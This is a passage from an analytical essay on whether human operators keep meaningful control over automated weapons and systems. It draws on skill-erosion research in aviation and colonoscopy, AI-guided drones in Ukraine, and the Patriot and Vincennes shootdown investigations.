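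There were only four trainees, so the result may reflect talent. Dresp-Langley inferred each trainee's strategy from their times and errors rather than assigning it, so "favoured precision" partly restates the result. The surgeon would probably also have improved with more sessions. Placing a cube tests hand control, whereas deciding whether to abort mainly takes judgement. Still, the advice seems sensible for operators too, because a trainee can learn to press "abort" within two seconds without learning when it is needed, which is harder.

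### Is stepping in early a fault?

Whether early intervention is a beginner's mistake, as the tunnel experiment suggests, depends on the loss each kind of error causes. Let *p* be the chance that intervention is necessary, *N* the loss from a needless intervention, and *L* the loss from failing to make a necessary one. Intervening is the better choice when *p* × *L* is greater than (1 − *p*) × *N*, or equivalently when *p* is greater than *N* ÷ (*N* + *L*).

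Suppose a needless intervention wastes two minutes of a tunnel robot's time and leaving it stuck wastes eight. The operator should step in once the chance that it is stuck exceeds 2 ÷ (2 + 8), or 20%. Now suppose a weapon is approaching a building where families may be sheltering, and its commander considers a wrongful strike 99 times as bad as a needless abort. The operator should abort once the chance that families are there exceeds 1%. Someone who intervenes at the first sign of trouble would waste a lot of the robot's time but might be well suited to supervising the weapon.

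An abort also leaves more options open, because the commander can usually order another attack the next day but nobody can undo a strike. This is a reason to abort early, unless the target is about to do serious harm.

Missile defence is different because the operator's decision may be to fire. If a ship's crew wait too long, they may lose the ship. If they fire too soon, they may destroy an airliner, as the crew of the *Vincennes* did. When the two losses are about equal, the threshold for firing is a 50% probability that the contact is hostile, and neither haste nor caution is safer. The crew can improve their chances only by getting better information or more time.

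Waiting is useful only if something may change. The experienced people in the tunnel experiment waited because the robot often recovered by itself, and each extra second helped them judge whether it would. A crew tracking a missile on a steady course may learn nothing new in its last ten seconds, so if they are going to fire, they gain nothing by waiting.

### Twenty-five seconds

How long an operator can safely wait also depends on how quickly they can notice the first sign of a problem, understand it, decide what to do and do it, since all of this has to happen within the intervention window.

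Suppose, in a hypothetical case, that an operator must send an abort signal within 25 seconds of the first sign that a weapon is heading for the wrong target. Suppose also that an expert is faster than a novice only at understanding the situation.

| | Novice | Expert |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Noticing | 4 seconds | 4 seconds |
| Understanding | 8 seconds | 3 seconds |
| Deciding | 5 seconds | 5 seconds |
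| Acting | 2 seconds | 2 seconds |
| Total for one weapon | 19 seconds | 14 seconds |
| Time to spare | 6 seconds | 11 seconds |
| Total for two weapons in turn | 38 seconds | 28 seconds |

Either operator can stop one weapon in time. The expert can watch for five seconds longer than the novice before starting to decide, in case the weapon corrects itself. A novice who waited as long as the expert could miss the deadline, because novices take longer to understand the situation. Some of the novices' haste in the tunnel may therefore have been a reasonable response to their slowness, although that task put them under much less pressure.

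Actual times vary, and the slow cases matter most, as they do with drivers. Suppose the totals in the table are medians and actual times follow a long-tailed (lognormal) distribution, with about one attempt in six taking at least 35% longer than the median. The novice would then miss the deadline about 18% of the time and the expert about 3%. An assessor who saw the novice succeed in three or four trials could easily conclude that the two were equally safe.

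If two weapons go wrong at the same moment, neither operator can stop both in time by handling them one after the other. The expert would miss the second deadline by 3 seconds and the novice by 13. If the operator could see at a glance that both weapons needed attention, noticing would take 4 seconds instead of 8, and the expert would finish both in 24 seconds. A stopping rule written during preparation would also save 4 seconds if it cut each decision from 5 seconds to 3. The novice would still need 34 seconds with either change. A second operator, or a single control that stops both weapons, would help the novice more than small time savings like these.

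Even the expert can miss deadlines when cases keep arriving, which is a concern where AI helps to produce targets quickly. Suppose a new case arrives every 10 seconds, each must be handled within 25 seconds of arriving, and the operator deals with them in order. The expert falls another 4 seconds behind with each case and first misses a deadline on the fourth, while the novice misses one on the second.

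## How automation supplies and erodes skill

Engineers can build some of an expert's skill into the equipment. If a novice with that equipment hits the target as often as an expert, there seems to be little reason why control should depend on the operator's skill.

Devitt considers an arrow with stabilisers that return it to the path its archer programmed, and compares it to Tomahawk cruise missiles and loitering munitions. These weapons keep heading towards a target that a person selected. In Devitt's view, a human does not control such an arrow, even though it operates "in abidance with human intent".

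This distinction fits badly with the example of the two archers. Nobody controls an ordinary arrow after releasing it either, yet Devitt says the expert has meaningful control of the shot. A self-steering arrow corrects for gusts, so its landing point depends more on the archer's decision than an ordinary arrow's does. If control means that the outcome reflects a person's decision, the stabilisers seem to give the novice more control.

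But the stabilisers only keep the arrow on course. Devitt imagines a child walking into a targeted building after launch. An arrow that doesn't adjust for the child would still hit the building, and more reliably than one without stabilisers. Devitt thinks it seems just for a projectile to abort by itself in this case, but does not settle whether people would still have meaningful control of it. Under Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's tracking condition, they could still have control if the projectile aborts because someone decided beforehand that it should spare children.

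### Sights that hold the shot

Some rifle sights take over the timing of a shot. The shooter marks a target through the sight and holds down the trigger. A computer works out where the bullet would go, and the rifle fires only when the aim is right.

In an invented example, a novice's aim is on the target 10% of the time and an expert's 60%. If they fired at random moments, they would hit with 10% and 60% of their shots. If both used a perfect sight that checked the aim twice a second and let the rifle fire only when the aim was on the target, they would hit with every shot. Assuming the checks are independent, the novice would wait 5 seconds on average for the rifle to fire and the expert 0.8 seconds. The difference in skill becomes a difference in speed, which still matters if the target is about to move out of view.

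A sight like this supplies aim and fine timing, but the shooter still chooses the target and decides whether to fire. The rifle is equally precise whether the target is a farmer or a soldier. The shooter can also cancel the shot by releasing the trigger at any moment before the rifle fires.

### Drones that finish the flight themselves

Ukraine's forces use many first-person-view (FPV) drones, which pilots fly by watching video from the drone's camera. Russian jamming often cuts the radio link before the drone reaches its target. With terminal guidance, the pilot picks a target while the video still works, and software on the drone stays locked on to it after the link fails. DroneXL's *Ukraine’s AI Drone Revolution Hits Hardware Reality* (2025) compares this to a camera's autofocus and describes it as fairly standard across the FPV fleet.

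The most quoted figures come from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), an American think tank. According to Euromaidan Press' *We try anything that can kill more Russians*, CSIS reported that autonomous navigation raised the share of successful attacks from 10–20% to as much as 80%, and that operators of the new drones needed only 30 minutes of training. CSIS's *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare* describes the navigation equipment as small add-on modules that fit many kinds of drone.

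These figures do not come from a controlled comparison of novices and experts. CSIS attributes the improvement to removing the need for constant manual control and for a stable link, but only the first change replaces a pilot's skill. If jamming cut off 60 of every 100 drones before they reached their targets, even a perfect pilot could hit with at most 40.

RBC-Ukraine, relaying a report in *Le Monde*, describes tests of the TFL-1, a module made by the Ukrainian company The Fourth Law that guides a drone over the last 400–500 metres. The first ten launches all hit, but ten is a small sample. A module that hit 75% of the time would still score ten out of ten in about one such test in 18.

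Soldiers disagree about AI targeting. One who took part in trials of the TFL-1 said it could track a moving target from 400 metres. Another, quoted in Euromaidan Press' *Ukraine drones AI swarms*, called AI targeting "raw, unfinished tech" that performed poorly against vehicles on uneven ground. Even so, according to Trench Art, large-scale use began on short-range FPV drones in 2025 and on longer-range fixed-wing drones in 2026.

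Interceptor drones have changed quickly too. In October 2025, DroneXL wrote that they still relied on skilled pilots to fly high-speed chases by hand. In June 2026, Varenikova (2026) reported in the *New York Times* that there had been dozens of AI-assisted strikes on Shahed-type attack drones since November 2025, in which the interceptor locked on and finished the attack without further human intervention.

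### Accuracy, choice and calling off

Hit rates measure only how accurately an action is carried out, but an aid can also change who chooses the target and whether anyone can still call the action off.

| Aid | Accuracy | Who chooses the target | Can the operator call it off? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Self-steering arrow | Higher | The archer | No, and neither can the archer with an ordinary arrow |
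| Sight that holds the shot | Higher | The shooter | Yes, until the rifle fires |
| Drone with terminal guidance, link working | Higher | The pilot | Yes, if the design allows it |
| Drone with terminal guidance, link jammed | Higher | The pilot, before the link failed | No |
| Drone on a fibre-optic cable | Depends on the pilot, but jamming has no effect | The pilot | Yes, until impact |

Terminal guidance is troubling when a drone is jammed. A drone that loses its link without this guidance will probably miss, which is wasteful and dangerous for anyone underneath. Terminal guidance instead carries out the pilot's last decision, whatever has happened since. At an assumed speed of 25 metres per second, the last 400–500 metres take 16 to 20 seconds, which is long enough for someone to walk out of a building.

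A fibre-optic cable instead counters jamming by keeping the pilot in contact with the drone. Vitaliy Goncharuk, a former chair of Ukraine's Artificial Intelligence Committee, told Euromaidan Press that Russia had adopted cables on a large scale and that they had proved far more effective than AI-based targeting. A cable doesn't compensate for a pilot's lack of skill, but the pilot can still call off the attack.

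Better accuracy also makes a bad choice of target more harmful. Suppose a novice pilot chooses the wrong target in 10% of launches. At a hit rate of 15%, 100 launches produce 15 hits, of which an average of 1.5 are on the wrong target. At 75%, they produce 75 hits, 7.5 of them wrong. The proportion is the same, so an army that stopped after 15 hits would do no more harm than before, but one that still made all 100 launches would hit five times as many wrong targets.

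Thirty minutes may be enough to learn to fly a drone that steers itself on the final approach, but it is hardly enough to learn to tell an ambulance from a troop carrier on grainy video or to judge who is sheltering nearby. In June 2025 the Institute for the Study of War's *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet* noted that such drones still needed an operator to identify the target. Varenikova reports that some systems can now identify enemy vehicles on their own, and a few can single out soldiers. If armies also let the software choose targets, the operator's remaining skill will be in preparing the mission and monitoring it while the link lasts.

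So the objection holds for aim. A novice archer with a self-steering arrow has more control than one without, as long as the target was a good choice and remains one until the arrow lands. Control falls when an aid lets people act on choices they are bad at making, or when the action continues after they can no longer stop it.

### What automation leaves to people

Drone software takes over the part of the flight that its designers could automate. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge thought this pattern had a hidden problem, which she described in *Ironies of Automation* (1983), a paper mainly about industrial process plants. Designers who regard the operator as unreliable, she pointed out, still leave that operator every task they cannot work out how to automate. Those tasks are usually watching the machine and taking over when it fails.

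Taking over from an automated system requires practised manual skill. An experienced operator moves a plant's output smoothly to a new level with few adjustments, while an inexperienced one makes it swing above and below the target. Physical skill fades without use, so an expert who has spent months watching a machine may perform like a beginner. They may also be unable to tell whether an odd response comes from a fault in the plant or from their own clumsy control.

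Taking over from automation also requires knowledge. People recall best what they use often, and they learn how a plant behaves by acting on it and seeing the result. They also need to know the plant's current state. Bainbridge noted that operators who ran plants by hand might arrive a quarter or half an hour before their shift to get a feel for what the plant was doing. An operator who has to take over within seconds doesn't have time to do this.

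People take over from an automated system when something has already gone wrong, so they need more skill than usual when they have had the least practice. The system can make this worse by compensating for a growing fault, which hides the fault until it is beyond control. The first people to supervise an automated plant had usually run it by hand. Bainbridge reported a concern that these systems were "riding on their skills", which later operators could not be expected to have.

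The more reliable an automated system is, the less practice its operator gets at taking over. If a system needs a takeover every 200 hours, an operator who works 1,600 hours a year takes over eight times a year. If engineers make the system 20 times as reliable, the operator takes over once every two and a half years. Bainbridge concluded that the most successful automated systems may need the greatest investment in operator training.

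The automation can still make the system safer despite this loss of skill. If the operator used to mishandle 10% of takeovers and now mishandles half of them, the number mishandled still falls from 0.8 a year to 0.2. But the operator now contributes much less to the system's safety, and anyone who cites that operator as proof of human control is relying on someone who mishandles half of all takeovers.

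### Airline pilots without their computers

In *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014) tested 16 working Boeing 747-400 pilots in a simulator. The pilots averaged nearly 18,000 hours of experience, most of it in highly automated aircraft. The researchers switched off different aids and scored each pilot's flying. A second pilot carried out routine requests but offered no advice.

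The pilots could still fly by hand, although only two of the 16 said they ever practised with both the autopilot and the display that tells pilots how to steer switched off. When they flew this way during the arrival, they strayed more than 10 knots from an assigned speed in 7 of 48 cases, compared with 4 of 48 on autopilot. The differences between levels of automation in this phase were not statistically significant.

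The pilots did much worse at keeping track of the flight. A computer normally stores the route, follows the aircraft along it and shows its position on a map. Without that computer, only one pilot completed the arrival, the approach and the climb away from the runway without a significant error.

| Navigation task without the computer | Pilots who made a significant error |
| --- | --- |
| Flying to a radio beacon | 1 of 16 |
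| Setting the course for the final approach | 4 of 16 |
| Recognising the point at which to abandon the landing | 7 of 16 |
| Staying above the minimum altitude | 3 of 16 |
| Flying the published heading after abandoning the landing | 6 of 16 |

The researchers also secretly disabled the warnings that would normally identify a faulty instrument, then made instruments fail. When one altimeter failed, every pilot said something was wrong, but the five who did not check the other altimeters all left their assigned altitude. When all the airspeed readings became false, 15 of the 16 pilots flew slowly enough to set off the stall warning. Half of the pilots set it off at least four times, and one set it off 13 times.

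These pilots had kept their manual control skills but were weaker at noticing, understanding and anticipating, the skills a supervisor most needs. Bainbridge had expected physical skills to fade too, particularly the judgement of how much to move a control and when. Casner and colleagues found those skills only somewhat rusty, perhaps because the pilots had learned to fly by hand thoroughly at the start of their careers. Pilots who train mostly on automated aircraft may not retain them as well.

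About every two minutes, an experimenter asked the pilots what they were thinking about. They reported thoughts unrelated to the flight 20% of the time with the navigation computer on and 5% of the time with it off. Pilots whose minds wandered more made more navigation errors (a correlation of 0.56). Casner and colleagues suggest that pilots who stop following the flight while the computer navigates lose the ability to navigate without it. A simpler explanation that also fits the correlation is that some people are less attentive than others in every condition.

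Casner and colleagues could not measure how much skill the pilots had lost, because they tested each pilot once and had no scores from earlier in their careers. They cite a 1971 study by Mengelkoch and colleagues that did have earlier scores. Its participants learned to fly on instruments, then stopped flying altogether for four months. Their hand-eye skills held up well, but their memory for procedures and their other mental skills deteriorated significantly. Airline pilots who use an autopilot, however, still watch every flight.

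### Doctors without their AI

The most discussed recent evidence of lost skill concerns colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera and removes growths that could become cancerous. AI systems can mark possible growths on the screen. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) examines four Polish centres that introduced such a system in late 2021 and then used it only on randomly chosen days.

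The researchers compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before and the three months after AI was introduced. The 19 doctors had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies. They found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4% of 795 patients before the introduction and 22.4% of 648 patients after it. The difference remained after the researchers adjusted for the patients' age and sex.

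The fall in detection rates may have had another cause. Poland suspended its national screening programme in January 2022, which let the centres take more patients from their waiting lists, and the number of examinations rose from 795 to 1,382. The doctors may have been seeing different patients, or hurrying. Zhou (2025), a Stanford gastroenterologist, points out in the commentary *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy* that the researchers had no record of how long doctors spent inspecting the bowel, which strongly affects what they find. Detection rates also fell most at the two centres where they had been highest, as would happen if those rates had been high partly by chance.

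The examinations done *with* AI are another reason for doubt, because doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of those patients, which is also below the original 28.4%. If AI helps at all, a fall in both groups suggests that the patients or the working conditions had changed. Budzyń and colleagues suggest instead that the doctors had become worse and the AI only partly made up for it, and the data are consistent with both explanations.

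In a letter to the journal, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) accept the finding but dispute the word "deskilling". They prefer "skill reallocation", because doctors who rely on AI to spot growths may pay more attention to exposing the whole bowel wall or deciding what to do next. They consider this harmless as long as hospitals preserve the abilities people need when the AI is absent or wrong. In a reply to this and other letters, three of the original researchers describe their study as a way of generating hypotheses and call for trials to test whether the effect is real.

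In one such trial, since published as *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after their use of AI. The researchers counted the colonoscopies in which the doctors found at least one polyp of 5 millimetres or more.

| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
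| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Seven inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Six experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

AI helped the inexperienced doctors while they were using it. After it was turned off, neither group performed significantly better or worse than at the start. The inexperienced doctors' apparent gain after AI largely disappeared once the researchers adjusted for differences between doctors. These doctors were also still learning, and the first and last phases were on average 17 months apart, so ordinary progress could have hidden a loss of skill.

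Pedersen and colleagues think the two studies may both be right. The Polish doctors were still using AI on other days when the researchers measured their unaided work, whereas the Norwegian doctors had stopped. The decline may therefore disappear once doctors stop using AI, which would make it look more like a lapse of attention than a lost skill. The difference matters for training, but in either case a patient could get a worse examination on the day the AI breaks down.

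Other evidence is thin. The editorial *Long-term learning and not deskilling* presents a longer colonoscopy study by Okumura and colleagues as a reassuring sign. In *Augmentation or erosion*, Sánchez (2026) reviewed AI in medical diagnosis and found only one study, the Polish one, in which doctors' unaided performance fell after routine AI use. Sánchez concluded that nobody yet knows how large or lasting such effects are.

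### Keeping skill in use

The most direct remedy is to do the job by hand from time to time. Bainbridge suggested a short period of manual control in every shift, with simulator practice where that was impractical. Van de Sande and colleagues recommend scheduling work with the AI switched off and keeping separate records of how well doctors perform with and without it.

It is not clear whether such practice works. The Polish doctors were already working without AI in almost half their examinations, and their detection rate still fell. If AI caused the fall, that much unaided work did not prevent it. One possible reason is that a doctor who misses a growth seldom learns of it. Practice on recorded cases with known answers might help more than the same number of hours on the ward.

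Operators also have to practise the particular skills that are fading. Eleven of the 16 airline pilots said they sometimes flew with the autopilot off but the steering display on, so they were practising following a computer's instructions. Casner and colleagues doubt that this keeps a pilot's reading of the instruments sharp. They recommend more practice at navigating and diagnosing faults, for which a simulator on an ordinary computer may be enough.

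Training with simulated failures has a mixed record. Seven of the pilots said that their airline's regular training at least sometimes covered puzzling instrument readings, yet they handled the three failures no better than the others. Casner and colleagues suspect that airlines rehearse a few familiar faults, so pilots learn to handle those faults but not to investigate a strange one. Bainbridge had already warned that nobody can simulate a fault that nobody has thought of. She recommended teaching general strategies and using faults that are new to the trainee. She also advised against deliberately making the real machine fail to keep operators alert, because they would stop trusting it.

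Bainbridge thought practice could not prepare operators for failures that develop within seconds. She argued that the response to such failures has to be automatic, and that nobody should build the plant if engineers cannot make that response reliable and the consequences of failure are unacceptable.

People can also learn a skill by practising with automated help. In *Operation and Imitation under Safety-Aware Shared Control* (2019), people practised operating a machine while software stepped in to keep it safe, and the benefit lasted after the researchers removed the software. In one environment, nobody who began without help succeeded. However, the researchers compared people who tried the task unaided first with people who tried it unaided after using the software, and the second group had already had more practice. Still, the result suggests that a beginner may learn more from practising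 with software that keeps the machine safe than from failing repeatedly.

Automated assistance has to leave the person something to do. The robot arm in *Learning to Share Autonomy Across Repeated Interaction* (2021) learned to assist its user in fewer than ten interactions. The paper warns that a user who is confident that the robot has recognised the task may stop steering and rely entirely on the robot.

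### How long it takes to learn to share control

Half an hour of training can make someone competent without making them good. Chiou, Talha and Stolkin (2019), in *Learning effects in variable autonomy human-robot systems*, asked 20 people to send a simulated rescue robot through an obstacle course and back. They could steer it with a joystick or click on the map and let it drive itself. For half of them, the robot's software could also switch between the two modes. Everyone first trained for 20 to 25 minutes and had to complete a practice course within a time limit without colliding.

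Each person then ran the real course five times. Their average time fell from 291 to 280 seconds when only the person could switch modes, and from 292 to 282 seconds when the software could too. One of the experimenters, who had long experience with the robot, took 273 and 272 seconds respectively. Five runs closed a little over half of the gap between them and the experimenter, and people were still improving after about an hour and a quarter. The experiment does not establish how many trials would be enough. A little of the improvement may also have come from learning the route, because they repeated the same course.

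The experienced operator let the robot drive itself about 60% of the time, compared with nearly 80% for the participants on their last run. This is only one operator, but the difference would make sense if beginners have yet to learn when to take the joystick.

### Controls that fit existing skill

Designers can also try to keep an old skill useful when they introduce a new machine. In one kind of surgery, doctors use a guidewire to help thread a thin tube, or catheter, through a patient's blood vessels. They work under X-rays, so engineers have built robots that let them do it from another room. Surgeons who tried an earlier robot complained that its controls moved nothing like a catheter, so they could not use their existing technique.

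Yang, Guo and Bao (2022), in *An Isomorphic Interactive Device for the Interventional Surgical Robot*, replaced those controls with a real catheter and guidewire that the surgeon pushes, pulls and twists. Five experts and five novices tried both sets of controls on a model of human blood vessels. The novices finished sooner with the new ones. The experts were only 0.78 seconds faster on average, in a task that took about 36 seconds in one demonstration. The "experts" had practised on models and knew how surgeons work, but Yang and colleagues do not say they were surgeons.

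That is a small gain, and an experiment on speed cannot show whether surgeons who use the robot for a year keep their manual skill. The idea is still sensible, for monitoring as well as for manual work. Bainbridge argued that if people must check a computer's decisions in detail, the computer has to reach them by a method and at a pace that people can follow, even when a faster method exists. Automatic systems should also fail obviously. Checking a decision gives operators some practice at the task if they can follow the machine's reasoning, but if they see only the answer, they mostly practice agreeing with it.

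## Operators and automated weapons in combat

Air-defence crews have supervised highly automated weapons in combat for decades. When they shoot down the wrong aircraft, official investigators often reconstruct what the operators knew, what they had learned beforehand and how long they had to act. But nobody can rerun the event with a more skilled crew, so it is a matter of judgement what difference more skill would have made.

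### A Tornado over Kuwait

Patriot is an American system for shooting down aircraft and missiles. In semi-automatic mode, it fires only if an operator authorises the shot, while in automatic mode it fires unless an operator stops it. On the night of 22 March 2003, during the invasion of Iraq, a US Army Patriot battery shot down a Royal Air Force Tornado that was returning to its base in Kuwait, killing both crew members.

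The British Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004) summarises the air force's inquiry. The Patriot battery was watching for Iraqi ballistic missiles. As the Tornado began its descent, the system classified it as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars, heading for the battery. The battery's crew sent an electronic query that a friendly aircraft's transponder should answer automatically, but got no reply. They had about a minute to decide, and they fired, as their rules for self-defence allowed.

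Poor preparation had left the crew with little information. Patriot's criteria for an anti-radiation missile were broad enough to cover the many types in use around the world, so a descending jet could also meet them. The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew could reach headquarters only by radio through a neighbouring battery and lacked complete information about the air traffic. They had not loaded the codes for a simpler, unencrypted query that all coalition aircraft used. The Tornado's transponder also had a fault, probably a power failure that the cockpit instruments did not show. The inquiry concluded that a reply to the encrypted query would have prevented the shootdown.

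The crew checked the aircraft's identity, so their monitoring failed mainly because they lacked information. Training mattered most in their decision about when to fire. The Army had taught Patriot crews to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. The crews had practised recognising generic threats, but not the particular threats Iraq posed or the signs of a false alarm. The inquiry thought that if the crew had waited, Patriot would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed.

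Waiting would have been dangerous if the track had been a real missile. To judge whether to take that risk, the crew would have needed to know how Patriot tends to misclassify aircraft and how likely they were to face an Iraqi anti-radiation missile. Operators who knew this might have held fire, but operators who were only better at what the Army had taught would probably have fired sooner. The most reliable remedies were a working transponder and narrower criteria, neither of which depended on the crew's skill.

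### An order to get ready

In the second shootdown, on 2 April, Patriot destroyed a US Navy F/A-18 and killed its pilot. In *Patriot Wars*, John Hawley (2017) explains how a precaution adopted after the first shootdown contributed to the second. Hawley is an engineering psychologist at the US Army Research Laboratory who had worked with Patriot and similar systems for more than 35 years.

Commanders wanted a chance to review targets before Patriot fired again. They left the batteries in automatic mode but put the launchers on standby, so the system could select a target but not launch at it. Radar interference then produced a false ballistic missile track. The tactical director, an officer at battalion headquarters, ordered the batteries to bring their launchers to ready.

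The director meant only to make the launchers ready, but with the batteries in automatic mode, this removed the last obstacle to firing, and the first available launcher fired. Near the end of its flight, the interceptor switched on its own seeker to look for the ballistic missile and found the F/A-18 instead.

Hawley thinks the director either did not know which mode the batteries were in or forgot under pressure. A director who had practised with this arrangement would probably not have given that order for an unconfirmed track, so more skill would probably have saved the F/A-18. But the precaution was new, so nobody could have practised much with it. The arrangement also used one command for both preparing to fire and firing, which made the mistake more likely.

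An Army board recommended reprimanding the director for not aborting the engagement after launch, because it believed there was enough evidence by then to abort. Hawley calls this hindsight bias and thinks the crews in both shootdowns did what they had learned to do.

Sharkey argues against giving people only a short time to veto an attack, and cites the shootdowns of the F/A-18 and the Tornado as examples of the errors this causes. The F/A-18 is the better example. Hawley implies that the batteries were already in automatic mode when the Tornado was hit, but the Ministry of Defence describes a crew who decided to fire. If the Ministry is right, asking for a person's approval did not prevent the mistake.

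### What Patriot crews had learned

Patriot's automatic mode came from Safeguard, a 1970s American system for stopping nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Almost anything Safeguard detected there would have been a threat. Patriot operates at lower altitudes, among airliners and friendly jets, where Hawley considers its rules too "brittle" to handle ambiguous cases. The automatic mode also gave operators few points at which they could influence an engagement, other than by stopping it. When the Army first fielded Patriot in 1984, it advised against using that mode.

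In the Gulf War of 1991, ballistic missiles arrived too fast for people to work through each step of an engagement, and the Army came away confident in automatic operation. It then used less experienced crews and gave them less training. Hawley warned about the consequences in a 1992 paper but could not persuade the people who developed the system and its training. The Army laboratory did not publish a version of the paper until 2005. Hawley recalls a member of the investigating team saying that the 1992 paper had predicted everything that happened.

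The Army's board criticised the training for emphasising "rote drills" over critical thinking. Crews qualified by carrying out set procedures correctly, which is a poor test of whether they would notice that the machine was wrong. In Hawley's view, an automated weapon with a badly trained crew is in effect fully automated, even if someone is at the controls.

After the second shootdown, the US Air Force took away the batteries' authority to fire, even in self-defence, and Patriot launched no more missiles in that war. This made another mistake less likely but would have made the batteries little use against a ballistic missile, which might have hit before the crew got permission to fire. Later the Army increased oversight of decisions to fire, put incidents like those of 2003 into its training, and taught crews how to question Patriot's classifications.

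In 2017, Hawley still found the training too short and thought routine transfers moved operators on before they became proficient. Similar mistakes still occurred in tests of new software, especially when events departed from the script. Crews who had memorised the 2003 incidents as two more examples would probably struggle with a third kind of incident.

Hawley is also unsure that better training would be enough. The general who asked for help after the shootdowns described the job as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". Hawley thinks people are very bad at staying alert in such conditions and at working out what is going on when something finally happens. Expecting them to supervise a complex weapon reliably may therefore be unreasonable, however skilled they are. This conclusion comes from someone who has spent a career on one system. Hawley also cites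 submarine crews and air traffic controllers as exceptions who do stay wary for long periods.

A more recent incident shows how hard it can be to learn from such mistakes without an inquiry. New Lines Magazine's *A Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait Points to the Peril of AI* discusses the loss of three American F-15s but leaves open whether a Patriot battery or a Kuwaiti fighter shot them down, and whether the jets' transponders or the equipment querying them had failed. The incident is therefore not yet evidence about Patriot crews.

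### Seven minutes aboard the *Vincennes*

On 3 July 1988 the cruiser USS *Vincennes* shot down Iran Air Flight 655, an Airbus on a scheduled flight from Bandar Abbas in Iran to Dubai with about 290 people on board. The ship's Aegis system recorded radar data, so investigators could compare what the equipment showed with what the crew reported. The US Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988) gives this sequence of events, with times in GMT and distances in nautical miles.

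| Time | What Aegis recorded | What the crew did |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 06:47 | Aircraft taking off, 47 miles away | Labelled it "unknown, assumed enemy" |
| 06:50 | Climbing through about 6,000 feet, 34 miles away | Reported an F-14 fighter |
| 06:51 | Climbing through about 7,000 feet, 29 miles away | Told headquarters they intended to fire at 20 miles |
| 06:52 | Climbing through about 10,000 feet, 20 miles away | The captain held fire |
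| 06:53:45 | Climbing through about 12,000 feet, 14 miles away | Reports that it was descending began about now |
| 06:54:05 | Still climbing | The captain turned the firing key |
| 06:54:43 | At 13,500 feet, 8 miles away | The first missile hit |

The captain, Will Rogers, learned of the aircraft less than four minutes before turning the firing key. The *Vincennes* was fighting Iranian gunboats throughout that time. One of its two main guns had jammed, and the ship was turning so sharply to keep the other on target that books and equipment fell off desks in the control room.

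An identification supervisor reported an F-14 after briefly seeing a military transponder code that the Navy associated with those fighters. The airliner was sending a civilian code the whole time. The supervisor had selected the airliner's track as it took off, but the device that read transponder codes did not automatically follow a selected aircraft. For almost 90 seconds, it kept picking up signals from the area around Bandar Abbas, which was also a military airfield. The military code may have come from a military aircraft on the ground.

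Once someone had called the aircraft an F-14, other details seemed to fit. It had left a military airfield, was heading for the ship and did not answer repeated warnings. It was also three or four miles from the centre of its air corridor, although the corridor was 20 miles wide. Crew members had checked the airline timetable, but the flight had left 27 minutes late. One officer stood up and said it might be a commercial aircraft, and the captain raised a hand in acknowledgement.

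The captain could have fired at 20 miles but waited, partly because the aircraft was not giving off a fighter's radar signals. Waiting was sound in principle because it gave the crew more evidence. The aircraft kept climbing, which made an attack less likely. But during the last 20 to 30 seconds before the decision, an operator, the tactical information coordinator, repeatedly and incorrectly told the captain that it was descending.

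### A trained crew that had practised something else

The Navy rated the ship at its highest level of readiness, and its crew had done well in exercises. In one near the Philippines, they had picked out 17 attacking aircraft from other traffic, mainly by using an encrypted transponder code that friendly military aircraft carry. The code cannot be used to tell an Iranian fighter from an Iranian airliner, because neither has it.

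The crew had also left for the Gulf at short notice, missing part of a fleet exercise and two exercises designed for ships going there. Kahneman and Klein's conditions for reliable intuition suggest a specific weakness in their training. They had plenty of practice at detecting attackers but probably little at recognising an airliner while under fire.

Recent experience in the Gulf may have reinforced operators' mistaken expectation that an aircraft worth challenging was almost always military. In the month before the shootdown, American ships there challenged aircraft by radio 150 times. Of these challenges, 125 went to Iranian military aircraft and only two to airliners, even though more than 1,000 commercial flights crossed the Gulf every week.

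Rogers had also reorganised the control room before reaching the Gulf. He moved his best air-warfare officer to a seat beside him to advise him and handle radio reports to headquarters. A less experienced officer, who had learned the job mainly by doing it, took over the post that normally coordinates the ship's air defence. The change removed a check on what the adviser heard.

The new coordinator had trouble even with the controls, pressing the wrong buttons for more than a minute when prompted to select a weapon. Meanwhile, another operator asked more than 20 times for permission to assign a missile-guidance radar. The delay did not save anyone, but it shows that a team can lose skill at a post when its commander reassigns its members.

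The experienced adviser, who had served on the ship for five years, accepted the reports of a descent without checking the readout on his console, which would have shown that the aircraft was climbing. He later said he had no reason to doubt people he had worked with and found reliable. Rogers relied on the adviser, and did not normally use his own readout because others had more training in reading it. Each person's trust was reasonable on its own, but as a result nobody senior looked at the altitude.

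### Stress, a wrong number or a bad display?

The investigators called in a Navy psychiatrist and a physiologist to explain why the crew's reports differed from the recordings. The specialists thought stress and fixation on the task might have led the coordinator to distort the data without realising it. They called this *scenario fulfilment*, in which someone already convinced that an attack is under way makes new information fit that belief. Recognition-primed decisions can fail in the same way.

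This explanation is plausible but hard to test. The specialists arrived after the formal hearing had closed, and the crew's memories were unreliable. Several people remembered an altitude of about 7,800 feet. The US Department of Defense's investigators traced at least one of these memories to the altitude of the falling wreck about half a minute after the first missile hit.

They also considered simpler explanations. The coordinator may have read out the distance, which really was falling, and others may have taken it for the altitude. Or the coordinator may have confused the two figures on the readout. Haste alone could explain either mistake, without any distortion in thinking.

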